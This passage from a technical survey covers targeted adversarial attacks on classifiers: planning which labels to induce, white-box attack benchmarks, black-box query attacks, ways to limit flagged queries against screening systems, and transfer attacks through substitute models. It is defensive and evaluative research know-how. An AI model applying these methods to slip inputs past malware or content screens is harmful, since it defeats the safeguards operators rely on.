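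The stricter versions are more informative. Without slack, UBM found no plans at ε up to 0.0025, then succeeded in 9.2% of trials at 0.005, 67.9% at 0.01 and 99.9% at 0.05. Without its two adjustments, CRM found no plans up to 0.01 and succeeded in only 14.0% of trials at 0.05 and 30.3% at 0.1. Both used the same attacks, but UBM's averages don't show how many inputs the attacks fail to move out of their own class.

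A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that these stuck inputs cause most of CRM's failures. When every target mix is equally likely, the chance that all k target shares are above the floors set by stuck inputs is

F^(k − 1)

where F is the highest possible fooling rate. For the speech model, this gives 23% at ε = 0.05, 42% at 0.1 and 56% at 0.15. CRM actually found plans in 14.0%, 30.3% and 46.2% of trials, so other obstacles account for a smaller part of the failures. Vadillo and colleagues also counted a trial as failed if either half of the recordings had no plan, which lowers the measured figures.

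Smoothing without the other adjustment raised CRM's success at ε = 0.05 from 14.0% to 70.6%. If smoothing adds one imaginary observation per set, the estimated share of stuck inputs falls from 12.5% to about 2.5%, and the same calculation gives a success rate of 76%. Smoothing therefore seems to help mostly by underestimating how many inputs are stuck; the inputs themselves are still stuck when the attack begins.

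### When planning makes a difference

When Vadillo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the other attacks, the four planning methods ranked in roughly the same order. EWTM was always the most accurate but had the lowest fooling rate, and AM was always the least accurate. But the gaps between the methods depended on the attack's reach.

With PGD and Carlini–Wagner, most moves between classes worked, and at similar rates, so even AM, which doesn't use information about reach, was highly effective. FGSM could make far fewer moves, and its reach varied a lot between pairs of classes. The methods that use information about reach had a much clearer advantage with FGSM, although CRM failed to find a plan in a few trials (fewer than 4%).

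To see why, suppose the attacker plans to send half the inputs of one class to X and half to Y. If an input can't be moved to its planned class, the attacker moves it to the other one if possible, and otherwise it stays in its original class. The table assumes that whether an input can reach X is independent of whether it can reach Y.

| Reach to X and Y | Sent to X | Sent to Y | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
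| 90% and 90% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 30% and 30% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 49% |
| 90% and 10% | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% |

If the attack reaches X and Y often and about equally often, the attacker can follow almost any plan as written, because few inputs stay in their original class and X and Y keep their planned proportions. If Y is hard to reach, the attacker has to know this in advance, aim at Y whenever possible and make up the rest of Y's share from other source classes. In the last row, this could raise the share sent to Y from 5.5% to at most 10%.

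An attacker with the weights can often make up for a crude plan by using more computation on each input. A strong attack with a simple plan is therefore the main concern when assessing a classifier. The transition matrix helps more when the attack is constrained, for example by a tight distortion limit or too little time for repeated steps.

The experiment doesn't show which of the four attacks is best, and Vadillo and colleagues warn against using it to compare them. They deliberately limited some attacks to see how well the planning methods worked under those limits. They also chose a separate range of ε for each attack and measured ε in different norms.

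### Comparing attacks under the same limit

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 20 gradient attacks more evenly by limiting each to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. That allows about 1,000 ordinary steps, compared with 30 in the speech experiments. They tested 102 implementations on five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a selection of these on four classifiers for ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650.

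They scored each attack by how close its changes came to the smallest change that any of the attacks had found for the same image. A score of 100% means that it matched the smallest known change every time. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Norm | Attack | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | APGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 90.8% | 992 | 992 |
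| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | 998 | 998 |
| ℓ2 | APGD | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 40.6% | 256 | 255 |

APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and PDPGD and DDN are also iterative and adaptive. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size. A good implementation of plain PGD still came fourth under the ℓ∞ norm. FGSM needed more than one pass here because Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which it worked.

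DeepFool scores low because it stops as soon as the label changes, leaving most of the allowed change unused. Although the method is known for finding small changes, the one it has found by then may be far from the smallest. An owner who tests with DeepFool alone could therefore underestimate how many classes an attacker can reach within a tight ε.

The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, one library's version of APGD scored 97%, while the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two used different loss functions by default. An owner who tested with the weaker version might think the classifier was robust when the attack was just poorly configured. The owner can get a better estimate by running several attacks and counting a class as reachable if any of them reaches it.

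These scores are for untargeted attacks on images, so they don't measure how often each attack could reach a chosen class, whether in images, speech or text. One result is still partly relevant to targeted attacks. The attack with the highest ℓ∞ score on both datasets (97.6% and 99.2%) was a version of APGD that tries several target classes in turn and keeps the best result. An attacker who already tries every target to control the class mix is therefore using one of the most effective known ways to get any wrong label.

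### What a chosen label costs in distortion

A targeted attack needs at least as large a change as the best untargeted attack, because the chosen class is only one of the wrong classes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues measured the difference in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026). They took photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated images, and reduced each to four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For each size, they ran an iterative gradient attack on the most robust of 16 classifiers to find the smallest change it could for each image.

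The reported mean squared error at which 90% of attacks succeed was higher when the attack had to produce a chosen label than when any wrong label would do. It was 2.2 to 3.9 times as high averaged over target classes, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as high for the hardest target class. Because the error is squared, these ratios exaggerate the difference in terms of ε. Their square roots give the ratios of ℓ2 distances, which are about 1.5 to 2.0 on average and 1.7 to 2.5 for the hardest class.

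The next table converts their results into the typical change in each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Images | Size in pixels | Any wrong label | Chosen label, average | Chosen label, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 64 × 64 | 6.6 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Seeds | 400 × 400 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Food | 64 × 64 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Food | 400 × 400 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| AI-generated | 64 × 64 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
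| AI-generated | 400 × 400 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In the 400-pixel images, the hardest target class required a change of at most about 4 levels out of 255. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found no pair of source and target classes for which the attack was infeasible in practice. Some changes are so small that saving the image as an ordinary file, which rounds each value to a whole level, might undo them.

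Each value has to change less in a larger image, but this doesn't help an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 limit. A 400×400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one, and for the food images the total ℓ2 distance needed to reach a chosen label rises from about 3.7 to 8.5. Comparisons between classifiers at different resolutions therefore depend on whether ε limits the change to each value or to the whole image.

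Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative increase in perturbation needed to choose the label vanishes as the number of input values grows. The proof assumes that every class takes up at least a fixed fraction of the input space, and that the inputs of each class are spread out enough for their density to stay bounded. Their own measurements count against the second assumption, because the region each class's images occupy shrinks very quickly as the resolution rises. The experiments are better evidence, and in most of them the increase was smaller at higher resolution but did not vanish. For the AI-generated images, the ratio of squared errors rose from 2.27 at 128 pixels to 3.90 at 400. The researchers attribute such exceptions to the difficulty of estimating ratios between very small numbers.

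Choosing the label may require smaller changes than these ratios suggest. The step size was tuned for the untargeted attack but fixed for the targeted one, which may have made the targeted changes larger than necessary. The classifiers in the comparison had also mostly been fine-tuned on attacked inputs (adversarial training), and the ratio could differ for ordinary models. Many plans also don't need 90% of attacks to succeed. An attacker who has to change the label on only a third of a class's inputs can pick the ones that need the smallest changes.

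Still, an owner who knows only how much distortion an untargeted attack needs can use these results to estimate roughly how much a targeted attack needs. If an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to give 90% of images some wrong label, a distance of about 2 will probably be enough for a typical chosen label, and 2.5 for a hard one.

### Accepting any of several labels

Some attackers can accept any label from a certain group. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, give the example of someone who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly. Making a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign, a no-entry sign or a much lower speed limit would work. The paper defines group-based robustness as a model's ability to resist attacks that make it classify inputs from one set of classes as any class in another set.

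The obvious method is to run a targeted attack towards each acceptable class, which multiplies the cost by the number of classes. Picking one at random costs less but fails more often. Lin and colleagues instead changed the loss function, so that a single attack aims at the whole group. One version, called MDMAX, is

the sum, over all classes i outside the group, of max( Zᵢ + δ − Z_best, 0 )

where Zᵢ is the score of class i, Z_best is the highest score within the group, and δ is a tiny positive number. If the classes outside the group score 5 and 3 and those inside it score 4 and 1, the loss is 1, because only the class with 5 is ahead of the best one in the group. The loss reaches zero when a class in the group takes the lead. Since the attack recomputes Z_best at every step, it can switch to another class in the group if that one becomes easier to reach.

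Their other loss, MDMUL, keeps every class in the group as a possible target. For each one, it adds up how far ahead of it the classes outside the group are, then sums the logarithms of these totals. In the example, the totals are 1 and 6. When either total reaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the attack has succeeded.

Lin and colleagues tested the losses on traffic signs, faces and general images, and MDMAX on movie reviews as well. The new losses found about as many successful changes as trying every class, and divided the computation by up to the number of acceptable classes. They succeeded up to 15 times as often as attacking one random target with the same computation, though the advantage will be smaller when most of the classes in the group are easy to reach.

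Standard tests don't measure this risk well. Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several traffic-sign classifiers, changing only the random starting weights. Among the copies of each classifier, group-based robustness correlated at most weakly (between −0.4 and 0.4) with accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. Two copies that looked equally robust in the usual tests could therefore differ a lot in how easily an attacker could make them mistake speed-limit signs for stop signs. An owner worried about a particular group of labels has to test that group.

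When an attacker wants to steer the class mix, group attacks suit goals that concern totals. If the aim is to halve the number of posts labelled "anger", any other emotion will do, so the attacker doesn't need to try each one. But the classifier's easiest classes will then probably receive most of the posts, and the resulting mix may look odd. To control the mix within the group, the attacker has to go back to individual targets or remove each class from the group once it has received its share. Removing classes this way would fill the easy ones first and leave the hard ones until last, when fewer of the remaining inputs can reach them.

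Lin and colleagues also studied attackers who have several inputs and need several different wrong labels, such as burglars who must pass as three different bank employees. Their strategies estimate each input's chance of reaching each class and try the most promising pairs first, which took up to 99% fewer attempts than choosing pairs at random. An attacker with the weights can make failed attempts in private, so the strategies mainly save computing time. They would help more if the attacker had to send every attempt to the real classifier.

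## When the attacker can only send queries

An attacker without the weights can't compute gradients directly and has to infer what they would show from the scores or labels the classifier returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger than those that use only labels. Both kinds usually have a budget, a maximum number of queries per input, because queries can cost money, take time or attract attention.

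### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the attacker wants to know how one number in the input affects the target class's score, f. They can raise that number by a small amount δ, send the result, then lower it by δ, send that, and calculate

( f(x + δe) − f(x − δe) ) ÷ 2δ

where e has a 1 in the position of that number and 0 everywhere else. A recording of 16,000 numbers therefore needs 32,000 queries for a single gradient step. ZOO, an early attack of this kind, took over 2 million queries on average for an ImageNet picture, according to Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*.

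Later attacks change all the input's numbers at once in a random direction and use one query to measure how much the score changes. The attacker estimates the gradient by averaging many such directions, weighting each by the change it produced. With 160 random directions and 16,000 numbers, a small step along this rough estimate raises the score about a tenth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But one exact gradient takes as many queries as about 200 of these steps.

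Choosing a target lengthens the search and also makes progress harder to measure. If the target starts with a probability of 0.0002 and a change raises it to 0.00022, a service that reports three decimal places returns 0.000 both times. An attacker who wants any wrong label can instead track the probability of the original class, which might fall visibly from 0.95 to 0.93. When a service returns only the top few scores, attackers with a fixed target often start from an example of the target class, so that the target's score is visible, and gradually move that example towards the original input.

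### Searching without a gradient

Random search is simpler. The attacker proposes a change, sends the altered input, and keeps the change if the score improves. SimBA, for instance, takes a change from a prepared list, tries adding it, and tries subtracting it if adding didn't help. Genetic attacks keep a population of altered copies, score each copy with one query, and combine the best ones. Suya and colleagues judged the genetic attacks of the time less query-efficient than gradient estimation. In both kinds of search, the attacker learns from each query only whether the change they tried helped and by how much.

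Aiming at a target can save queries when the attacker is free to choose the nearest wrong class. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, took attacks that only lower the original class's score and made them switch, early on, to raising the score of whichever wrong class was leading. On ImageNet, this improved random search by up to 27 percentage points on one classifier, because the search stopped drifting between classes. It didn't help a gradient-estimation attack or attacks whose loss already compares the original class with its closest rival. The extra queries that targeted attacks need come from having to reach a class fixed in advance, which may be far away.

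### Following the boundary with labels alone

Label-only attacks work at the boundary of the target class, where even a small change can alter the label. The attacker typically starts from an example that the classifier already labels as the target. This example is usually far too different from the original input, so the attacker reduces the difference.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, express this as a search for the best direction θ from the original input x. The quantity to minimise is

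g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the classifier outputs the target at x + λθ ÷ ‖θ‖

The attacker measures g by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes about 10 queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original interval. Comparing a slightly different direction usually takes only one query. If the classifier still outputs the target at the current distance, the new direction is at least as good. HopSkipJump, a standard label-only attack, tests many points around the boundary in this way and averages the yes-or-no results to estimate a direction for its next step.

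Each test gives the attacker at most one bit, which is whether the classifier's label is the target. The attacker also has to find an input that the classifier labels as the target before there is any boundary to follow, whereas almost any large disturbance will produce some wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often moving in a given direction reached a randomly chosen target class at any distance. Directions taken from a picture of some other class reached the target 21.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and 0.5% on ImageNet. With directions taken from a picture of the target class, the rates were 38.7%, 11.9% and 10.1%.

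The GuidedRay attack makes varied copies of a target-class picture by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise, and uses one query on the direction each copy gives. Variety matters more than the quality of any single direction. In a test on CIFAR-10, similar and varied directions worked about equally often (38% and 40%), but a set of 200 similar directions contained at least one that worked in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for a varied set.

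### How far a few thousand queries go

Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per dataset, each with a randomly chosen target class and one image of that class to start from. All the attacks used only the labels the classifier returned. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded within each budget, with perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
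|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 8.7 | 31.8 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 | GuidedRay | 2.3 | 5.3 | 21.6 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 16.6 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 35.5 |

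The ImageNet limit allows each colour value to change by up to 51 levels out of 255, which people would notice, so those figures make the attacks look more effective than they are. The same paper reports results for RayS, an attack that starts without a picture of the target class. With 5,000 queries, RayS gave 93.4% of ImageNet pictures some wrong label at ε = 0.03, but it never produced a chosen label, even at ε = 0.2.

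Adversarial training greatly lowers these rates. GuidedRay's success rate within 5,000 queries was 5.7% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 81.0% without that training. *RobustBlack* (2024) also reports that black-box attacks are less effective against an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

Xu and colleagues instead measured the size of the change, as the mean ℓ2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. These are the results for ARS-OPT-S, their best label-only targeted attack, on two classifiers. They tested untargeted attacks only up to 10,000 queries.

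| Classifier | Goal | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Any wrong label | 25.0 | 10.4 | 3.9 | – |
| Inception-v4 | Chosen label | 59.2 | 37.5 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Swin Transformer | Any wrong label | 23.0 | 10.6 | 4.0 | – |
| Swin Transformer | Chosen label | 34.8 | 20.9 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

For Inception-v4, the chosen-label attack typically changed each colour value by about 8 levels out of 255 after 10,000 queries, compared with 2 for any wrong label. This is a ratio of 3.9, while the ratio for the Swin Transformer was 2.1. With gradients, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found average ratios of only about 1.5 to 2.0, so part of the gap here probably comes from the search rather than the distance to the target class. The classifiers differ, though, and Xu and colleagues always targeted the next class on ImageNet's list, which often puts related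 classes side by side, so their targets may have been easier than random ones.

Seeing the classifier's scores would help the attacker, but it is harder to say how much. In 2019 experiments by Suya and colleagues, a score-based attack reached the least likely class for 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images, using about 1,100 queries per success at a looser limit of ε = 0.05. These results are old and come from a different classifier, but they suggest that hiding the scores forces the attacker to use more queries without preventing the attack.

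### The cost of a success includes the failures

Published average query counts can mislead anyone estimating how many queries it takes to steer many inputs. Yuan and colleagues average over successful attacks only, whereas *STROKE* (2026), a study of attacks that cover small parts of a picture, counts each failed attack as using the full query budget. The last column below recalculates Yuan and colleagues' averages with failures included, assuming each failed attack used all 5,000 queries.

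| Images | Attack | Success rate | Queries, successes only | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 81.0% | 1,628 | about 2,800 |
| CIFAR-10 | RayS | 38.9% | 1,664 | about 9,500 |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay | 30.4% | 2,287 | about 13,700 |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 40.2% | 1,169 | about 8,600 |

GuidedRay and RayS appear to need equally few queries on CIFAR-10 only when failed attempts are left out. At 2,800 queries per success, altering 3,000 inputs takes 8.4 million queries.

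The planning trials would take even more queries. At GuidedRay's CIFAR-10 average of about 2,270 queries per attempt, the 66,000 trial attacks of Vadillo and colleagues would take 150 million. Trying all nine wrong classes on every CIFAR-10 image would take about 20,400 queries per image. Drawing one target at a time would take about 2,800 per image, if successes on different targets are independent. An attacker limited to queries will therefore probably skip the trials, start from a simple plan and draw the target first.

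Giving up early can also reduce the number of queries per success. On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeds on 17.1% of pictures within 500 queries, so an attacker who always stops there needs at most about 2,900 queries per success, roughly a third of the number needed with a 5,000-query limit. Starting with 30 pictures of the target class raises the success rate at 500 queries to 36.2% and brings the queries per success below 1,400. An attacker steering many inputs towards the same class can reuse those pictures. On CIFAR-10, stopping at 500 queries would slightly increase the queries per success, because many attacks there need 1,000 queries or more.

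### Taking the cheap inputs first

Early stopping works because some inputs take far fewer queries than others. Suya and colleagues found that the tenth of their ImageNet pictures needing the fewest queries took 1,522 each on average, compared with 14,828 for the whole set. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 51 and 933. Recent label-only attacks show the same pattern. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), one untargeted attack had a mean of 1,088 queries but a median of 572, so a minority of inputs that needed many queries pulled up the mean.

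An attacker whose plan needs only some of the inputs can leave the difficult ones alone. In the earlier three-class example, the plan that took the least effort moved only 60% of class A, so the attacker could skip the hardest 40%. But nobody knows in advance which inputs those are.

Suya and colleagues designed their hybrid batch attack around this problem. It assumes that the attacker sees the classifier's scores and has substitute models for the same task. For each input, the attacker first computes a targeted attack on the substitutes and sends the result to the real classifier. If it works, the attacker has used only one query for that input. Otherwise, the attacker starts a score-based attack from that result, still measuring ε from the original input.

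The tests used undefended models, with ε = 0.05 under the ℓ∞ norm and the least likely class as the target. On CIFAR-10, 63.6% of the candidates worked at once, and the average number of queries per success with NES, a gradient-estimation attack, fell from 1,091 to 340. On ImageNet, only 3.4% worked at once, and the average fell from 18,797 to 14,430. The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, which can't be right if these averages are. Most failed candidates were still better starting points than the original images.

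Before sending any queries, the attack also ranks the inputs by how many substitutes their candidates fool, breaking ties in favor of those that needed fewer gradient steps. After one query per input, it re-ranks the failures by how far the target class's score is behind the leading class's. The next table shows the total queries needed to reach a given number of successes on 100 ImageNet pictures, using AutoZOOM, another gradient-estimation attack.

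| Successes wanted | Random order | Ranked | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 45,136 | 39 | 2 |
| 5 | 135,406 | 18,351 | 3,992 |
| 10 | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |

The first few successes take almost no queries because about three candidates work immediately. After that, the number of queries rises steeply, although ranking still saves 72% of the queries for ten successes. Without the substitutes, ranking by the target's score was unreliable on ImageNet. It took fewer queries than random order to reach ten successes but more to reach the first (32,490 against 22,178).

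An attacker who wants a particular mix of output labels would have to rank the inputs separately for each planned change from one label to another. The inputs that are easiest to change overall may all come from one class, or may be easy to change only to a label that already has enough inputs.

Two other ideas in the 2019 paper worked less well. Retraining the substitutes on the classifier's outputs helped on handwritten digits but hurt on CIFAR-10, where the share of candidates that worked immediately fell from 65.6% to between 20% and 41%. Suya and colleagues also considered using the substitutes' gradients to guide the search, but dropped the idea after finding those gradients almost unrelated to the real classifier's.

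Later work revived the use of substitutes. When Xu and colleagues added gradients from two substitutes to their basic label-only attack on Inception-v4, the mean distance after 2,000 queries fell from 46.6 to 9.9 for any wrong label. For a chosen label it fell only from 65.5 to 43.9, and by 20,000 queries the advantage had almost gone (12.7 against 12.3). *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), which trains a generative model in advance, reports much larger gains on ImageNet. Its chosen-label attacks succeeded 93.71% of the time with 2.12 queries on average against one convolutional classifier, and 64.05% of the time with 60.26 queries against a transformer. With so few queries, the attack relies almost entirely on its advance training, so the result depends on how well that training suits the target classifier.

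### When some answers cost more than others

In systems that screen for malware or prohibited material, an input that the classifier flags can count against the account that sent it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore write the attacker's cost as

total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

They counted total and flagged queries on ImageNet, treating each picture's original class as the flagged one. All their attacks were untargeted and label-only. HopSkipJump took 1,752 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10, and 953 of them were flagged. RayS took 328 queries to reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, and 244 were flagged. Across the six attacks, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged.

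These attacks measure the distance to the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes about 10 queries for a tolerance of one thousandth, and about half of those queries fall on the flagged side. The attacker could instead start on the unflagged side and approach the boundary in tiny steps, which produces only one flag but may take 1,000 queries. As a compromise, the attacker can take coarse steps until the first flag, then go back one step and continue with fine steps, which produces two flags and takes at most about 63 queries.

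The tradeoff is favorable for RayS. Small steps and early stopping cut its flagged queries from 244 to about 103, while unflagged queries rose from about 84 to 290. The version with coarse and fine steps reduced both counts. For HopSkipJump under the ℓ2 norm, flagged queries fell only from 953 to about 610, while unflagged queries rose from about 800 to 1.1 million. That change helps only if a flagged query is at least roughly 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000 on some platforms, so the change could help or hurt.

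Later critics think this still understates the attacker's difficulties. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that millions of unflagged queries are also a serious cost, and proposes minimising the total cost instead. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender. The second objection is much stronger for someone steering a class mix, because at 103 flags each, moving 3,000 inputs out of a flagged class would produce about 309,000 flags. Moving them to a chosen label would probably produce more. Access to scores doesn't solve this, because score-based attacks usually start from the original input and collect flags until they succeed. The problem doesn't arise if the attacker only moves inputs between classes that nobody flags.

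### Correcting the plan along the way

An attacker with query access can see which inputs have changed class, which is a large advantage over a pure transfer attack. Suppose a plan needs 300 of 1,000 class-A inputs to become C. The attacker expects a 60% success rate and aims 500 inputs at C, but the real rate is 40%, so only 200 become C. An attacker who can see the labels then aims another 250 inputs at C to get the missing 100, while one who can't see them doesn't know to continue.

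This also removes most of the errors that come from the transition matrix. The attacker can keep a running count, stop aiming at a class once it has its share, and leave the remaining inputs alone. Random variation in a short run matters less too, because the attacker can correct for it before submitting the last inputs. An attack that produces a third class instead of its target may still be useful if that class is still below its share. But if only 250 of the 1,000 inputs can become C within the budget, the attacker still can't produce 300.

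All of this assumes that the owner doesn't count the test queries in the totals. If the owner counts every input the classifier receives, a search of 1,752 queries that returns the original label 953 times adds 953 to that class's total, far more than the one altered input removes. The attacker would then need to test elsewhere, such as on a separate copy of the same device.

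## When the attacker must work on a substitute model

An attacker who has neither the weights nor query access can only use transfer attacks, and never learns which inputs worked. The outcome depends on the landing rate, the fraction of attacked inputs that the real classifier assigns to their target class.

### Why attacks carry over, and why chosen labels do so less often

Classifiers trained for similar tasks tend to rely on many of the same features, such as textures and outlines, so a change that adds features of a dog for one model often does the same for another. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two main influences on transfer: the real classifier's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Complexity presumably matters because an attack can come to depend on the substitute's quirks, and a complex model has more of them.

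Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and applied them to other ImageNet classifiers, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. A single gradient step produced a wrong label for 49.2% of images on ResNet-50 and 54.6% on VGG-16, another convolutional network. Ten smaller steps raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%, because the extra steps fitted the changes to the images too closely to ResNet-50.

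Getting a chosen label to carry over requires closer agreement between the two models than causing any error does. A change that turns "cat" into "dog" on the substitute may lower the real classifier's score for "cat" without raising its score for "dog" enough, so a third class such as "fox" scores highest. With DeepFool, this can happen even on a single model.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) hypothesises that attacks transfer less often when their targets are more specific. CIFAR-10 has ten possible labels, while a speech recogniser has about 10²⁶ possible five-word outputs. If the hypothesis is right, a classifier with a few broad classes should be easier to steer by transfer than one with hundreds of narrow ones.

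The attacker also can't easily tell in advance which inputs will work. In the experiments in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), the expected rate of targeted transfer averaged 0.02 across starting points, and no starting point exceeded 0.6. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, even if they do well on average.

### Ways to raise the landing rate

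One improvement is to optimise for longer with a different loss. If the substitute gives the target class a probability of p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's raw score has size 1 − p. At p = 0.99 this is 0.01, so raising the score further barely reduces the loss. The substitute's label has changed by then, but there is little margin for differences between the models. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2021) instead maximises the target's raw score over about 300 steps. The gradient with respect to that score stays the same size, so the attack keeps widening the margin.

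Because the raw score can grow without limit, it can also outweigh other terms in the loss. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) gives this as the reason the term it adds, a bounded measure of how similar the internal features are, helped less with the raw-score loss.

Attackers can also compute the gradient at each step on shuffled, warped or resized copies of the picture, so that the change can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Several methods that do this require at least five forward passes per step, or 1,500 per picture over 300 steps.

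Wang and colleagues tested such methods with ResNet-50 as the substitute. They ran attacks for 10 steps when any wrong label would count as success and for 300 steps when the attack had to produce a chosen label. The table gives success rates in percent. The averages cover seven ordinarily trained classifiers: VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The last four use transformer designs, which process an image as a set of patches.

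| Method | Any wrong label, average | Chosen label, average | Chosen: VGG-16 | Chosen: Inception-v3 | Chosen: ViT | Chosen: Visformer | Chosen: Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T (learned mix of transformations) | 85.5 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 93.6 | 84.3 |
| BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | 84.5 | 27.0 | 27.2 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 55.8 | 29.2 |
| DeCoWA (local warping) | 81.8 | 25.9 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 58.3 | 31.5 |
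| OPS (transformations with random noise) | 96.5 | 23.7 | 19.7 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 34.3 | 24.8 |
| STM (mixing in restyled copies) | 79.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 19.6 | 3.4 | 28.2 | 14.5 |

The methods have similar success rates when any wrong label will do, but their average success rates for a chosen label range from 15% to 78%, so a classifier's owner can't infer one rate from the other. The Everywhere attack, which aims to place features of the target class in many regions of the picture, averaged 54.0% for a chosen label. Wang and colleagues describe it as the best in nearly every test, but in their own results L2T did better on all seven classifiers.

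These rates are also much higher than in the 2019 hybrid batch attack of Suya and colleagues, where 3.4% of ImageNet candidates worked immediately. That attack had a tighter distortion limit and always targeted the least likely class.

No single method gives a safe upper estimate of how often a targeted attack can succeed. Against an adversarially trained classifier, L2T produced the chosen label 0.2% of the time, while OPS did so 45.2% of the time. The choice of loss and substitute also matters. With VGG-16 as the substitute, *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports an average success rate of 0.2% for a plain cross-entropy attack and 10.2% after adding its method.

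Using several substitutes makes the change less dependent on any one of them. With a basic momentum attack, Wang and colleagues got a wrong label from Swin for 28.1% of images when they used ResNet-50 alone, and for 65.3% when they used four convolutional networks together. For ViT, the rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. These rates are for any wrong label, so the gain for a chosen label may differ.

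The other main approach is to match internal features instead of relying only on the final scores. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) is an early example. The attacker trains small auxiliary models to estimate how likely the output of one of the substitute's inner layers is to come from the target class, then changes the input to raise that probability. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a short round of feature matching after an ordinary attack. This raised the average success rate on four transformers from 9.5% to 13.8% with one substitute and from 0.4% to 1.2% with another, so the choice of substitute mattered more than the extra round.

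Some published rates use a looser definition of success. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the target is among the real classifier's five most likely classes. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, its three methods of generating altered images had average success rates of 20.7% to 30.1% on ResNet-101, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. The weakest method's rate fell from 20.7% to 16.7% when the count excluded images whose clean versions already had the target in the top five. The mix of predicted classes depends only on each image's top label, so the effect on that mix would be smaller still.

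### When the substitute has different classes

All these tests used substitutes with the same classes as the real classifier, but an attacker may not have such a model. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, studied attacks in which the target class isn't one of the substitute's classes.

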